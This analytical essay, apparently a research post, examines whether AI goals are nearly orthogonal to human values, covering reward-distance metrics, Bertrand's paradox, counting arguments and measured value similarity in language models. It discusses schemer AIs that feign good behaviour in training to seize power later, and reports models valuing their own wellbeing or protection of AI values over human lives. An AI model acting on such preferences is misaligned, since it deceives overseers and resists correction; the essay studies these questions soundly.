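| (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.6 | 53° |
| (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1) | −0.6 | 127° |

With the second set of weights, outcomes with more health usually have more wealth too, so the two agents mostly like the same outcomes. With the third, outcomes with more health usually have less wealth. The agents' preferences are the same in every row, so whether two goals are orthogonal depends on the weights we use.

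Wielandt's inequality limits the effect. If no outcome has more than κ times the weight of another, two goals orthogonal under equal weights have a cosine of at most (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) in absolute value. This bound is 0.6 for κ = 4, which the example attains, and 0.98 for κ = 100.

With no limit on κ, two goals can have any cosine between −1 and 1, as long as the agents agree about one pair of outcomes and disagree about another. In the earlier plot-of-land example, the humans and the AI both prefer a hospital to a school, so putting nearly all the weight on those two outcomes brings the cosine close to 1. But the humans prefer a hospital to a park and the AI prefers the park, so putting nearly all the weight on that pair brings it close to −1. Only identical goals and exact opposites keep the same cosine under all weights.

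Random goals are less sensitive to the choice of weights than particular pairs are, and they stay nearly orthogonal unless the weights change severely. Suppose we draw goals isotropically over 10,000 equally weighted outcomes, then measure their cosines with other weights. If κ is 4, the effective dimension is still at least 6,400. But realistic weights could be far more uneven, since most conceivable outcomes will never be available to anyone. If the weights fall as 1/i, the effective dimension is again about 58, which is too low to keep random goals nearly orthogonal.

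### Splitting an outcome into near-duplicates

The way we divide the list into entries can act as a hidden set of weights. Suppose we replace the school with a thousand schools that differ only in the colour of the front door. Neither the humans nor the AI care about the colour, so each version gets the same scores as the original school. If we count each entry once, the cosine between the two goals changes from 0.034 to −0.41. If we split the landfill into a thousand versions instead, the cosine becomes 0.26.

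In both cases the nominal dimension rises from 4 to 1,003, although the agents disagree about nothing new. An isotropic draw over the longer list would describe an AI with strong, unrelated opinions about every door colour. Because such an AI is equally likely to favour any entry, it would build a school with probability 99.6%, up from 20%. Splitting the landfill instead would make a landfill just as likely, so we could produce almost any forecast by choosing which option to split.

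Slight preferences among versions of the same use barely raise the effective dimension. Suppose the list contains 200 versions of each of the five uses. Under a random goal, the utility of each version is the sum of a standard normal term shared by all versions of that use and an independent normal term with a tenth of the standard deviation. After centring, the goals vary in 999 dimensions, but their effective dimension is about 4.1, compared with 4 for the original list.

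### How researchers compare reward functions

The problem of choosing coordinates arises in practice in reinforcement learning, where an AI learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A reward function assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each transition, in which the AI takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. To check a learned reward function against the intended one, researchers need to define a distance between them.

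Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first removes a redundancy called potential shaping. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Over a long run the added terms cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which the AI can't affect. The best policy (rule for choosing actions) therefore stays the same. EPIC replaces each reward function with a standard version,

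R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A from distributions that the researcher chooses. All shaped versions of a reward function have the same standard version.

The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a "coverage distribution" of transitions. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for opposite ones and about 0.71 for orthogonal ones. For rewards that depend only on the state, *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) applies this formula directly to the correlation. The three sets of weights in the health and wealth example then give distances of 0.71, 0.45 and 0.89.

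The coverage distribution plays the same role as those weights, and Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. In their maze experiments, four ordinary learned rewards ranked the same under all three distributions. But they also built a reward called "Mirage" to break the method. It matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way state, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. The distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.017 when they sampled transitions from random movement, almost zero when they sampled from an expert, and 0.397 when they mixed the two. The first and last distances correspond to correlations of 0.9994 and 0.68. Agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on average, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward.

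Gleave and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much true reward an AI loses by optimizing the wrong function. The limit is 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward, and K, which is at least 1, measures how poorly the coverage distribution matches what optimal agents do. But the loss can't exceed 2√K‖R‖/(1 − γ) whatever D is, so the first limit is informative only when D is below 1/8. That requires a correlation above about 0.97, and nearly orthogonal rewards have correlations near 0.

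*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) removes a second redundancy. If an AI can't control where an action takes it, only the action's average reward matters to its choices. We can therefore move reward between the possible landing states without changing the AI's preferences, as long as the average stays the same. Reward functions on |S| states and |A| actions have |S|²|A| entries, but removing both redundancies leaves only |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions.

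The reduction can be large. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) uses the example of a 10 × 10 grid with four possible moves. A reward function on that grid has 40,000 entries, so two isotropic draws would have a typical cosine of 0.005. Only 300 dimensions affect how the agent ranks its policies, and projecting the same draws onto them raises the typical cosine to 0.058.

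A STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when the rewards rank all policies the same way. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, as a share of the range of possible true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that in a given finite environment, any two distances with these properties agree up to constant factors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also requires a good distance to give both bounds.

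The uniqueness result still allows distances between goals to differ by constant factors, and these can matter a lot. The angles of 53, 90 and 127 degrees in the earlier table are all within a factor of 2.4 of one another. Goals that are almost identical by one of these distances are close by any other, though how close depends on the factors, but goals that are perpendicular by one distance may clearly agree or conflict by another. The result therefore supports claims that goals are nearly equivalent much better than claims that they are nearly orthogonal.

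The choices made in defining a distance also affect how well it predicts losses. Skalse and colleagues tested 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with the actual loss, and a STARC distance of the same form had 0.856. Changing how EPIC scales rewards and measures the gap between them lowered its correlation to as little as 0.052.

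In a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues expected a randomly generated reward to be orthogonal to the true one, which would put it at a distance of √2, or about 1.41. They measured 1.38. However, they also measured 0.90 for a shaped version of the true reward, which should have been at distance 0, so the agreement with 1.41 is weak evidence of orthogonality.

Later work has mostly looked for better ways to sample transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) observes that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike those in training, and that the rewards are unreliable on such transitions. It introduces a distance, DARD, that uses transitions closer to those that are physically possible. Nyanhongo and colleagues find that both methods do badly when a dataset contains only a small share of the possible transitions, and their method, SRRD, adds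 terms to compensate.

A small EPIC distance may not indicate success, even when researchers choose the coverage distribution carefully. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) samples 1,024 transitions from a competent policy and compares each designed reward with a reference reward. The rank correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on one set of tasks and 0.08 on another. Designed rewards can help an agent learn in ways that the reference reward doesn't, so these weak correlations don't mean the mathematics is wrong.

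All these distances get their weights from something other than the two goals, such as an environment, a policy or the researcher's judgement. That is reasonable for a robot in a known maze, but it is much less clear which transitions to include for an AI that might act anywhere.

### Bertrand's paradox

To talk about a random goal, we need a probability measure as well as a distance. Bertrand's paradox shows why "uniformly random" isn't enough to define one. If an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle and we pick a chord of the circle at random, the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we pick the chord.

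If we pick both endpoints at random on the circle, the answer is 1/3. With a corner of the triangle at the first endpoint, the chord is longer than a side only if the second endpoint falls on the opposite third of the circumference. If we instead pick a random radius, then a random point along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2, because the point must be in the inner half of the radius. If we pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc, the answer is 1/4, because the midpoint must fall in an inner circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area.

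All three methods are uniform, but in different coordinates. Let r be the chord's distance from the centre of a circle with radius 1. The second method is uniform in r, the third in r², and the first in the angle whose cosine is r. The word "random" alone doesn't determine which method to use, but a physical process can. If somebody throws long straws from far away onto a floor with a small circle drawn on it, the answer for the straws that cross the circle is 1/2, because the thrower isn't aiming at any part of the circle.

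A similar puzzle arises for goals. In 1,000 dimensions, the probability that a random goal is within 60 degrees of human values depends on how we draw the goal. It is about 10⁻⁶⁴ if the goal is isotropic, 1/3 if we first draw the angle uniformly from 0 to 180 degrees and then pick a goal at that angle, and 1/4 if we instead draw the cosine of the angle uniformly from −1 to 1.

A defender of the isotropic draw can object that the last two methods single out h, which someone who knew nothing about humans would have no reason to do. That is a good reason to reject those methods, but it doesn't select a unique alternative, because a distribution favours no direction only relative to a choice of weights. If we make the draw isotropic under the weights (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4), a random agent's utilities for the two rare outcomes are typically more than twice as far from its average as those for the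 two common ones. Equal weights produce no such difference. Moving from outcomes to features, or from features to the internal settings of a neural network, can change the distribution far more.

No isotropic draw exists if the list of coordinates is infinite. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, but symmetry would give them all the same average, so their sum would average zero if that average were zero and infinity if it were positive. Drawing a goal isotropically therefore requires cutting the list off first, and the choice of cutoff determines d.

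### Goals weighted by program length

Alignment researchers sometimes define a "random utility function" differently, as a random computer program that takes a description of an outcome and returns a number. A program of k bits has a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ, so a goal with a short description is much more likely than one that needs a long description. Some versions exclude programs that never finish or goals that no agent could feasibly pursue.

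Drawing goals by program length affects the cosine in two ways. First, two draws can produce the same goal, which has probability zero under the isotropic measure. If the most likely goal has probability 1/8, two independent draws are identical with probability at least 1/64, however many outcomes there are. Second, g and −g no longer have exactly the same probability, though their probabilities are broadly similar because reversing a utility function takes only a few extra bits.

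Under an isotropic draw, the chance that a goal reaches a given cosine with human values, h, falls exponentially with d. Under the program measure, the chance depends on the length of the shortest program that describes a goal close to h. If a 1,000-bit program could describe such a goal, the chance would be at least about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, even with a billion outcomes.

People who use this definition are usually pessimistic too. They hold that the attainable outcome a random utility function ranks highest would almost certainly be nearly worthless to humans, because human values take many bits to specify. This argument doesn't depend on vectors, high dimension or the theorem about random directions, so refuting the assumption that goals are drawn isotropically doesn't refute it.

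But the program measure has its own version of the coordinate problem, because a program's length depends on the programming language. A language designer could represent human values with a single symbol. Cross and colleagues point out that we can make any given function as likely or unlikely as we wish by choosing the language (formally, a universal Turing machine). They say that we would need a stronger assumption about the language that training effectively uses to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

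The probabilities that two languages assign to a goal can differ by at most a constant factor of 2ᶜ, where c is roughly the length of a program that translates between them. When people use program length to predict a long stream of data, the data eventually make this factor negligible. A single draw of a goal provides no such stream, so the factor remains. The objection that a language with a symbol for human values is cheating is an intuitive judgement about information that someone has put into the measure, though such judgements may often be sound.

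### Carlsmith's counting arguments

Most of the published debate about random goals concerns "counting arguments", in which people infer that a kind of AI is likely because there are many possible AIs of that kind. The near-orthogonality argument is closely related, but it uses area on a sphere instead of a count.

In his report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith applies such an argument to "schemers", AIs that behave well in training in order to gain power later. An AI that sincerely wants what its trainers reward needs a fairly specific goal, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour in training would help with nearly all of them. There are therefore "more" schemers than sincere AIs that earn high reward, so training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith notes that there may be infinitely many goals, so the argument needs a measure instead of a count.

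He calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't fully accept it, because it assumes that training is equally likely to select each individual model. Suppose we want to guess where Bob ate, and his neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If we don't know which cuisine he prefers, the ratio is some evidence that he ate Chinese food, but he may like Mexican food better.

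Carlsmith also considers how quickly training could select against scheming goals if they vastly outnumbered other goals. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal, a ratio he admits is made up. If each step of training can halve the remaining possibilities, 100 steps are enough to overcome that ratio, by the same reasoning as the earlier calculation of how many bits training needs. A large training run may have more than a million steps. But if schemers and other models earn exactly the same reward, and training has no other tendency to prefer one, even a million steps won't select against schemers.

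Carlsmith is moved by the version of the counting argument that he calls "hazy". A model can seemingly become a schemer in many ways and still earn high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think that training avoids them. He describes this argument as unprincipled and informal. It isn't a probability calculation, and it doesn't support anything like the tiny probabilities that come from an isotropic draw.

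### The attack from overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024) parody the counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A neural network that generalizes must compute a fairly specific function, while one that merely memorizes its training data can do anything on other inputs. There are "more" memorizers, so by the same reasoning training should produce one, but in practice trained networks usually generalize.

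One network learned to add four-digit numbers after training on 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of functions that answer those 992 correctly has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of these functions fail on the other problems. The network nevertheless learned to answer problems it hadn't seen. Researchers have found networks that memorize close to the ones that training produces, so an absence of bad solutions can't explain why the network succeeded on new problems.

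This example is evidence against the isotropic draw in particular. The correct answers form a vector with 100 million entries, which we can centre. If training had fixed only the entries for the 992 examples and left the rest at zero, the cosine with the correct vector would be about 0.003. Networks that generalize do far better, so they can't start from anything like an even distribution over tables of answers. A goal vector over outcomes is also a table of answers, so we should be equally reluctant to assume an even distribution over goal vectors.

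Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility equal probability when we have no reason to favour any. The rule gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities, as in Bertrand's paradox. They discuss a proposal by the philosopher Michael Huemer to apply it only to the most fundamental variables in an explanation. Even then, they argue, it wouldn't apply to goals, because an AI's goal is a summary of its behaviour and not a separate part that causes it. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

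A common reply is that earlier writers weren't using a uniform distribution over goals. They talked about complexity and bits, which suggests something closer to the program-length measure. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argues that counting and simplicity are two views of the same thing. Suppose a network has n bits of settings and a function needs only k of them. The other n − k bits are free, so 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ settings compute that function, which is a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the total. Counting every setting equally therefore weights functions by simplicity. On this measure, networks should generalize, because rules like addition need far fewer bits than tables that memorize the training examples and give arbitrary answers elsewhere.

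I find it hard to see how the parody could still refute *all* counting arguments after this reply, since it counts functions and the arguments it targets can count settings instead. But the reply creates a problem for anyone who wants to use high-dimensional geometry, because the theorem about isotropic directions doesn't apply once simplicity, rather than the number of outcomes, determines the probabilities.

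The reply also leaves open whether human-friendly goals are simple for a network that has learned a great deal about people. In the same comments, one participant mentions an experiment in which an AI trained on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training rounds fixed this, even though countless stranger goals would also have fit those rounds. Another commenter replies that a capable schemer would pass such tests whatever its goal, and that the game-playing AI was far from capable of such scheming. This objection fairly limits what the experiment shows, but it makes the pessimistic case depend on scheming being feasible and attractive for the AI, which can't be established by counting goals.

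Belrose and Pope are therefore right to reject a uniform distribution over goals or behaviours, but they claim more than this in their title and with their figure of 0.1%. Removing one bad argument for scheming should lower our confidence that it will occur, but how much depends on what else we know about training.

### The exchange of May 2026

The dispute resumed in May 2026, when a forum post used Bertrand's paradox to criticize counting arguments in AI safety. A commenter objected that the problem remains, because even if there are many ways to set up a space of goals, almost none of them gives a large share to minds that value human happiness. The author replied that this is also a counting argument, about sample spaces instead of goals, and has the same weakness.

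The commenter then proposed a specific space, all possible settings of an enormous neural network. Some settings would produce a superintelligence, the commenter argued, but only a vanishing fraction of those would be friendly unless somebody built very specific information into the distribution. The author considered this a more reasonable starting point but countered that, among all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishing fraction would give it legs. Yet legs are common among intelligent animals because selection favoured them.

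Part of the commenter's objection holds regardless of how many sample spaces there are, so the author's quip about counting them doesn't answer it. As noted earlier, no distribution of goals can strongly favour more than a few perpendicular directions. If a distribution favours human values, something about those values or about the process that generates the goals must explain why.

But the people who train AI systems supply specific information about human values, through human writing and human judgements of the AI's answers. The commenter's fraction describes networks before this information has had any effect. The example of legs shows that a trait's rarity among possible designs doesn't prevent it from arising once selection favours it. The example can't show that training favours friendliness in the same way. Legs helped animals only when they worked as legs, whereas an AI may receive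 the same reward for friendly behaviour whether or not it has a friendly goal.

The two ended up closer than they started. The author conceded that counting arguments provide some evidence, though less the further they are from how training really works. Purely as an illustration, the commenter suggested an astronomically small chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly, rising to about 20% if it comes from a pretrained model and maybe 50% after further training. If the first number could be wrong by thousands of orders of magnitude without much effect on the last, the count contributes very little to the estimate.

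## Measured similarity and dimension of values in people and language models

We can compare the preferences of trained systems instead of counting possible goals. If their goals were drawn isotropically in d dimensions, the cosines between different systems would cluster around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d. But the stated preferences of capable language models closely resemble one another. It is harder to establish whether these stated preferences are goals, and whether they resemble what people want.

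### Utilities fitted to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues report the best-known measurements in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes by answering only "A" or "B". The outcomes came from a list of 500, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked each question 20 times per model, ten times in each order, to cancel any bias towards the first option. The list gives 124,750 possible pairs, so they used an algorithm to select about 9,000 informative ones.

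They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome x as a normally distributed random quantity with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that the language model prefers x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fitting procedure adjusts the means and variances until these probabilities match the observed choices. The 500 means form the language model's utility vector.

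This vector predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices on pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for a simulated respondent who answered at random. Predictions were generally better for models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The largest models had preference cycles (x over y, y over z, but z over x) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples.

Mazeika and colleagues computed the cosine between the utility vectors of every pair among 21 models, ranging from a half-billion-parameter model to GPT-4o. Pairs of more capable models tended to have more similar vectors. They also grouped each model with the four closest to it in MMLU score and calculated how much the group disagreed about each outcome. The average disagreement had a correlation of −0.976 with MMLU score. Neighbouring groups share most of their members, which smooths the curve and inflates the correlation,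 but the trend is clear. If the vectors were drawn isotropically over 500 outcomes, 95% of the cosines would be within about 0.09 of zero, and similarity would not change with capability.

The suspected cause of this similarity is that developers train their models on overlapping data. If so, the 21 models are far from independent draws, and their similarity reflects a shared mean, which needn't point towards human values. GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

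Mazeika and colleagues also acknowledge that models may make different assumptions about the current state of the world. A model that believes cancer has already been cured might assign little utility to the news that cancer has been cured, so differences in belief can look like differences in values.

The cosine also depends on which outcomes are on the list. Nearly any agent that understands the words and has picked up a little of what people care about will rank a devastating asteroid below a free kayak. If a shared coarse ranking accounts for 90% of the variance in two agents' utilities, their cosine is 0.9 even when the remaining 10% comes from unrelated opinions about the details.

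### Replications in 2026

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested how stable fitted utilities remain when the model is doing a realistic task. They reduced the list to 50 outcomes and had five models make the choices in five contexts: a bare question, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script. Each model made 122,500 choices.

The overall ranking of the 50 outcomes changed little between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between two contexts. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the disagreements were concentrated within categories. Qwen3-30B's rankings of outcomes about human lives had a correlation of only 0.42 between its two most different contexts. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one human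 death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

Exchange rates were even less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. A single utility vector therefore summarizes a model's broad priorities well but its finer trade-offs poorly. Trhlik and colleagues also found that preferences depended on context most in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and least in the smallest model, so we can't assume that more capable models will have more stable preferences in every respect.

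*The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) found cycles in nearly all the models it tested on moral dilemmas that set abstract values, such as conformity and stimulation, against each other. No utility vector can represent a genuine cycle. *Utility Engineering* reported a cycle rate of under 1%, but on a different task. Cycles are much more likely among values that a model finds almost equally important, where the details of a dilemma can tip the choice, than among outcomes as far apart as a kayak and an asteroid.

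### Whether stated preferences are goals

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven newer models act on their preferences, as an agent with goals should. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure for religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%, so the models' preferences were again coherent.

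They then asked each model to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures. The instructions described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome was among the model's favourites, and in the other it was among its least favourite. Three other language models compared the entries without being told which version each came from.

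The version written for a favoured outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Telling the models directly how important it was to perform well produced a win rate of 76.8%, so they could have done better. They also responded to at least some consequences. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, their work beat a version with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time.

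The null result may only mean that the models did not treat the sponsor as real, or that they had learned to put the same effort into any harmless request. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting is still a statement of preference. On present evidence, a fitted utility vector describes how a model answers a certain kind of question, and it may or may not describe what the model would pursue as an agent.

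This limits what we can infer in either direction about more capable systems. A schemer of the kind Carlsmith describes would give the answers its trainers wanted whatever its goal, so future models could give similar answers while having very different goals.

### Similarity between models and people

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable evidence on how closely language models' values resemble people's, in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They used Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory of ten basic human values, which include security, benevolence, power and tradition. They turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions, each offering four actions that expressed different values. A respondent's value vector records how often they chose actions expressing each of the ten values.

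The study covered ten leading models, five American and five Chinese. Correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.99 to 1.00, and those between pairs of people from −0.79 to 0.98. The average model had a correlation of 0.99 with the average of 47 American participants, and of 0.91 on a standard questionnaire about the same ten values. Centring the ten scores leaves nine dimensions, in which correlation equals the cosine of the angle between two sets of scores. A direction drawn uniformly at random in nine dimensions would have a correlation above 0.91 with the human average about once in 8,000 draws, and above 0.99 about once in 46 million.

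The models look more uniform than people partly because of the study's design. Each model answered thousands of questions, while each person answered only about 107. For a value that a person chooses 10% of the time, the standard error is about three percentage points. When a question reappeared with its options in a different order, people gave the same answer 69.4% of the time. This noise makes people look more different from one another than they are. Averaging across people removes much of it, so a correlation of 0.99 with the average person doesn't mean that models agree this closely with a typical individual.

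Huang and colleagues also found that the values respondents claimed on the questionnaire correlated only weakly with those they chose in the scenarios (0.32 for models and 0.41 for people). So even for people, h depends considerably on how we measure it.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same ten values to compare 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, and its results were much less reassuring. The models formed a tight cluster at or beyond the edge of the human range. The two national populations farthest apart were separated by a distance of 0.484, and most models were farther than that from even their nearest country.

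Both results can be right, because correlation ignores the overall level and spread of a respondent's scores, while the distance that Zhang and colleagues use depends on both. A model that exaggerates every human priority by the same factor has a correlation of 1 with people but can still be far from them. Huang and colleagues also found that models and people occupied separate regions of a plot, and attributed this mainly to the models' larger scores. Correlation is the relevant measure for the argument from near-orthogonality, because that argument concerns only direction.

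Only 11 of the 21 representative models that Zhang and colleagues list are less varied than every human population, though they also claim this of models in general. In any case, it is strange to compare the variation in one model's repeated answers with the variation among a country's inhabitants.

Models can also agree with one another and differ from people. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared choices between risky options and found that leading models fell into two clusters, reasoning models and conversational models. Among the leading models, a version of Claude Haiku had the highest correlation with the human participants, at 0.42. The reasoning models were less like people than the conversational ones.

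Training can change the measured similarity. Mazeika and colleagues used language models to simulate an assembly of American citizens, then fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model to match the assembly's choices. Agreement on held-out questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. If two agents' utilities are jointly normal with correlation ρ, they rank a random pair of outcomes the same way with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. Under that assumption, the correlation rose from roughly 0.67 to roughly 0.96. A utility function drawn from an isotropic distribution would have agreed with the assembly about 50% of the time, so the model already had a good deal in common with the simulated citizens before fine-tuning. Real citizens may be less similar to a language model than simulated ones are.

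The Schwartz questionnaires used in all these tests cover only things that people are known to value, so a high cosine similarity on the ten human values doesn't rule out strong preferences about something else. An AI could agree with people about benevolence and security and still want to fill the universe with some object the questionnaires don't mention.

### How many directions people's preferences occupy

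The effective dimension of human values is the number of directions needed to describe the differences between people. Differences between whole countries seem to need very few. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel place countries on two axes, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values. These axes account for roughly 70% of the variation between countries in ten survey items. But averaging over a country's inhabitants hides most of the ways in which individuals differ, and answers to ten items can vary along at most ten dimensions.

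Political opinions may be even more concentrated. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities over 150 American policy proposals for several language models and for more than 30 politicians and party averages, then applied principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The first component, which separated left from right, accounted for 74.0% of the variance and the second for 8.8%. However the remaining variance is divided, these shares imply an effective dimension of about 1.8 in a space with 150 coordinates. But a language model simulated the politicians, and it may have made them follow their parties' positions more closely than they really do.

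Human values can have many dimensions even if people vary little. Principal components describe only how people differ. If everybody wants clean water equally strongly, that desire adds no variance and so appears in no component, yet it is part of h. People could differ along two axes while sharing thousands of concerns, and an AI that matched them on those two axes could lack all the shared concerns.

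In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the dimensions of preference in 550,000 pairs of responses to a prompt, with one response in each pair marked as preferred. They used a language model to convert each response into a vector of 2,048 or 4,096 numbers, subtracted the rejected response's vector from the preferred one's, and ran principal component analysis on the differences. Each component can then act as a scoring rule that predicts people will prefer whichever response lies farther along it.

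On a general benchmark, the first component alone was about as accurate as a scoring rule trained in the usual way (73.5% against 73.3% in the smaller model, and 86.9% against 86.2% in the larger). Later components specialized. In the smaller model, the component with index 9 picked the preferred response on 96.4% of questions about humour, compared with 69.0% for the ordinary scoring rule. The best of 100 components would score only about 65% by luck on a test of about 80 items, so luck does not explain this result. Most of the accurate components among the first 100 had an index below 40.

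That is some evidence that a few dozen directions capture the kinds of preference in these benchmarks, but it doesn't show that human values have only a few dozen dimensions. Each data point is a pair of texts, not a person, so the components reflect how responses differ as well as what people want. Some of the preference labels came from GPT models instead of humans. The tests covered only the first 100 components, so they would have missed any useful ones after those.

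Luo and colleagues' mathematical link between preference learning and principal components also has a gap. They first centre the differences between preferred and rejected responses, which removes the average difference, the main thing a scoring rule learns from. Their approximate equation then becomes Σw = (2λ/c)w, where Σ is the covariance matrix, w is the scoring rule, λ is positive and c is −1/4. A covariance matrix can't have a negative eigenvalue, so the only solution is w = 0. The benchmark results don't depend on this derivation.

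Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, asked how many directions are involved when training makes a model better behaved. Chaudhury compared a one-billion-parameter Llama model with a version that Meta had tuned to follow instructions. Using activation patching, Chaudhury ran both models on the same text, copied the activations (the numbers computed at one layer) from the tuned model into the original, and measured how much more strongly the original then favoured the response that people preferred. Copying only the four largest components of the activations at one layer had almost the same effect as copying all of them (161.6 against 160.3).

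This is weak evidence about values. It covers one pair of small models and 80 pairs of responses. The four components' share of the variance is about 15% in the text but 0.986 in the table. If the table is right, four components capture nearly all the variation in the activations at that layer, so we would expect them to reproduce the effect. The components also come from the tuned model's activations as a whole rather than from the change that tuning made, so they may have little to do with preferences.

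### A shared direction for bad behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing bad code, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, for example by giving false medical advice or expressing support for Hitler. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on different kinds of narrow bad behaviour moves models' activations along a shared direction. They extracted this direction from one fine-tuned model and used it to suppress misbehaviour in others trained on different data.

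If each kind of bad training pushed a model in an unrelated direction, removing one model's direction would leave the others almost unaffected, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. The result instead suggests that training on a new task often moves a model along directions it already uses, and that one of these corresponds roughly to good and bad conduct.

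An existing direction of this kind makes cosines near 1 and −1 more likely than under an isotropic draw. A modest amount of training might reverse a model's attitude toward good conduct if the model already represents such conduct, and this is in some ways more worrying than indifference. Such training might equally well strengthen a good attitude across many areas, which one commenter on LessWrong calls "emergent alignment".

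However, a direction in activation space describes a change in the model's internal state while it processes text, and we would need a separate argument to treat it as a utility function, which ranks outcomes. Fine-tuned copies of one model also inherit the same internal representations, so their agreement is weaker evidence about separately trained models.

### The low-dimensional bottleneck debate

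The LessWrong post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* cites findings from Luo and colleagues and from Chaudhury to argue that human values have few dimensions, and that this is the only reason an AI could learn them. Its author proposes that evolution controls human motivation through a small number of channels, so that small genetic changes can adjust behaviour. People's values may look inconsistent because these channels compress a lot of information and lose some of it. The author is confident in the direction of the argument but not in its numbers.

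The numbers come from a theorem by the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng about inferring a reward function from an expert's behaviour. If the reward is a weighted sum of k features, then it is enough to observe

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations, where γ is the discount factor, ε is the error we will accept and δ is the chance of failure. With the post's choices of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives these values.

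| Discount factor | k = 10 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (about 10 steps ahead) | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| 0.99 (about 100 steps ahead) | 120 million | 21 billion |

The author concludes that if we need 20 billion demonstrations to learn complex values, "we are doomed", and that fewer dimensions might save us by cutting that number by a factor of about 200. But the theorem only shows that this many demonstrations are sufficient, and a learner may need far fewer. In the earlier teacher and student model, about 1,040 yes-or-no labels were enough to reach a cosine of 0.5 in 1,000 dimensions. That task is different and its target is easier, but it shows that 1,000 dimensions alone don't make learning hopeless. In Abbeel and Ng's formula, looking ten times farther ahead multiplies the number of demonstrations by 100, which is more than half the effect of having 100 times as many features.

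The post also proposes a test. If values have about ten dimensions, predictions of a person's choices should improve quickly over the first 150 or so comparisons and then level off. The test would be worth trying, but the comparisons would have to cover the full range of what people care about, and predictions could also level off because people answer inconsistently.

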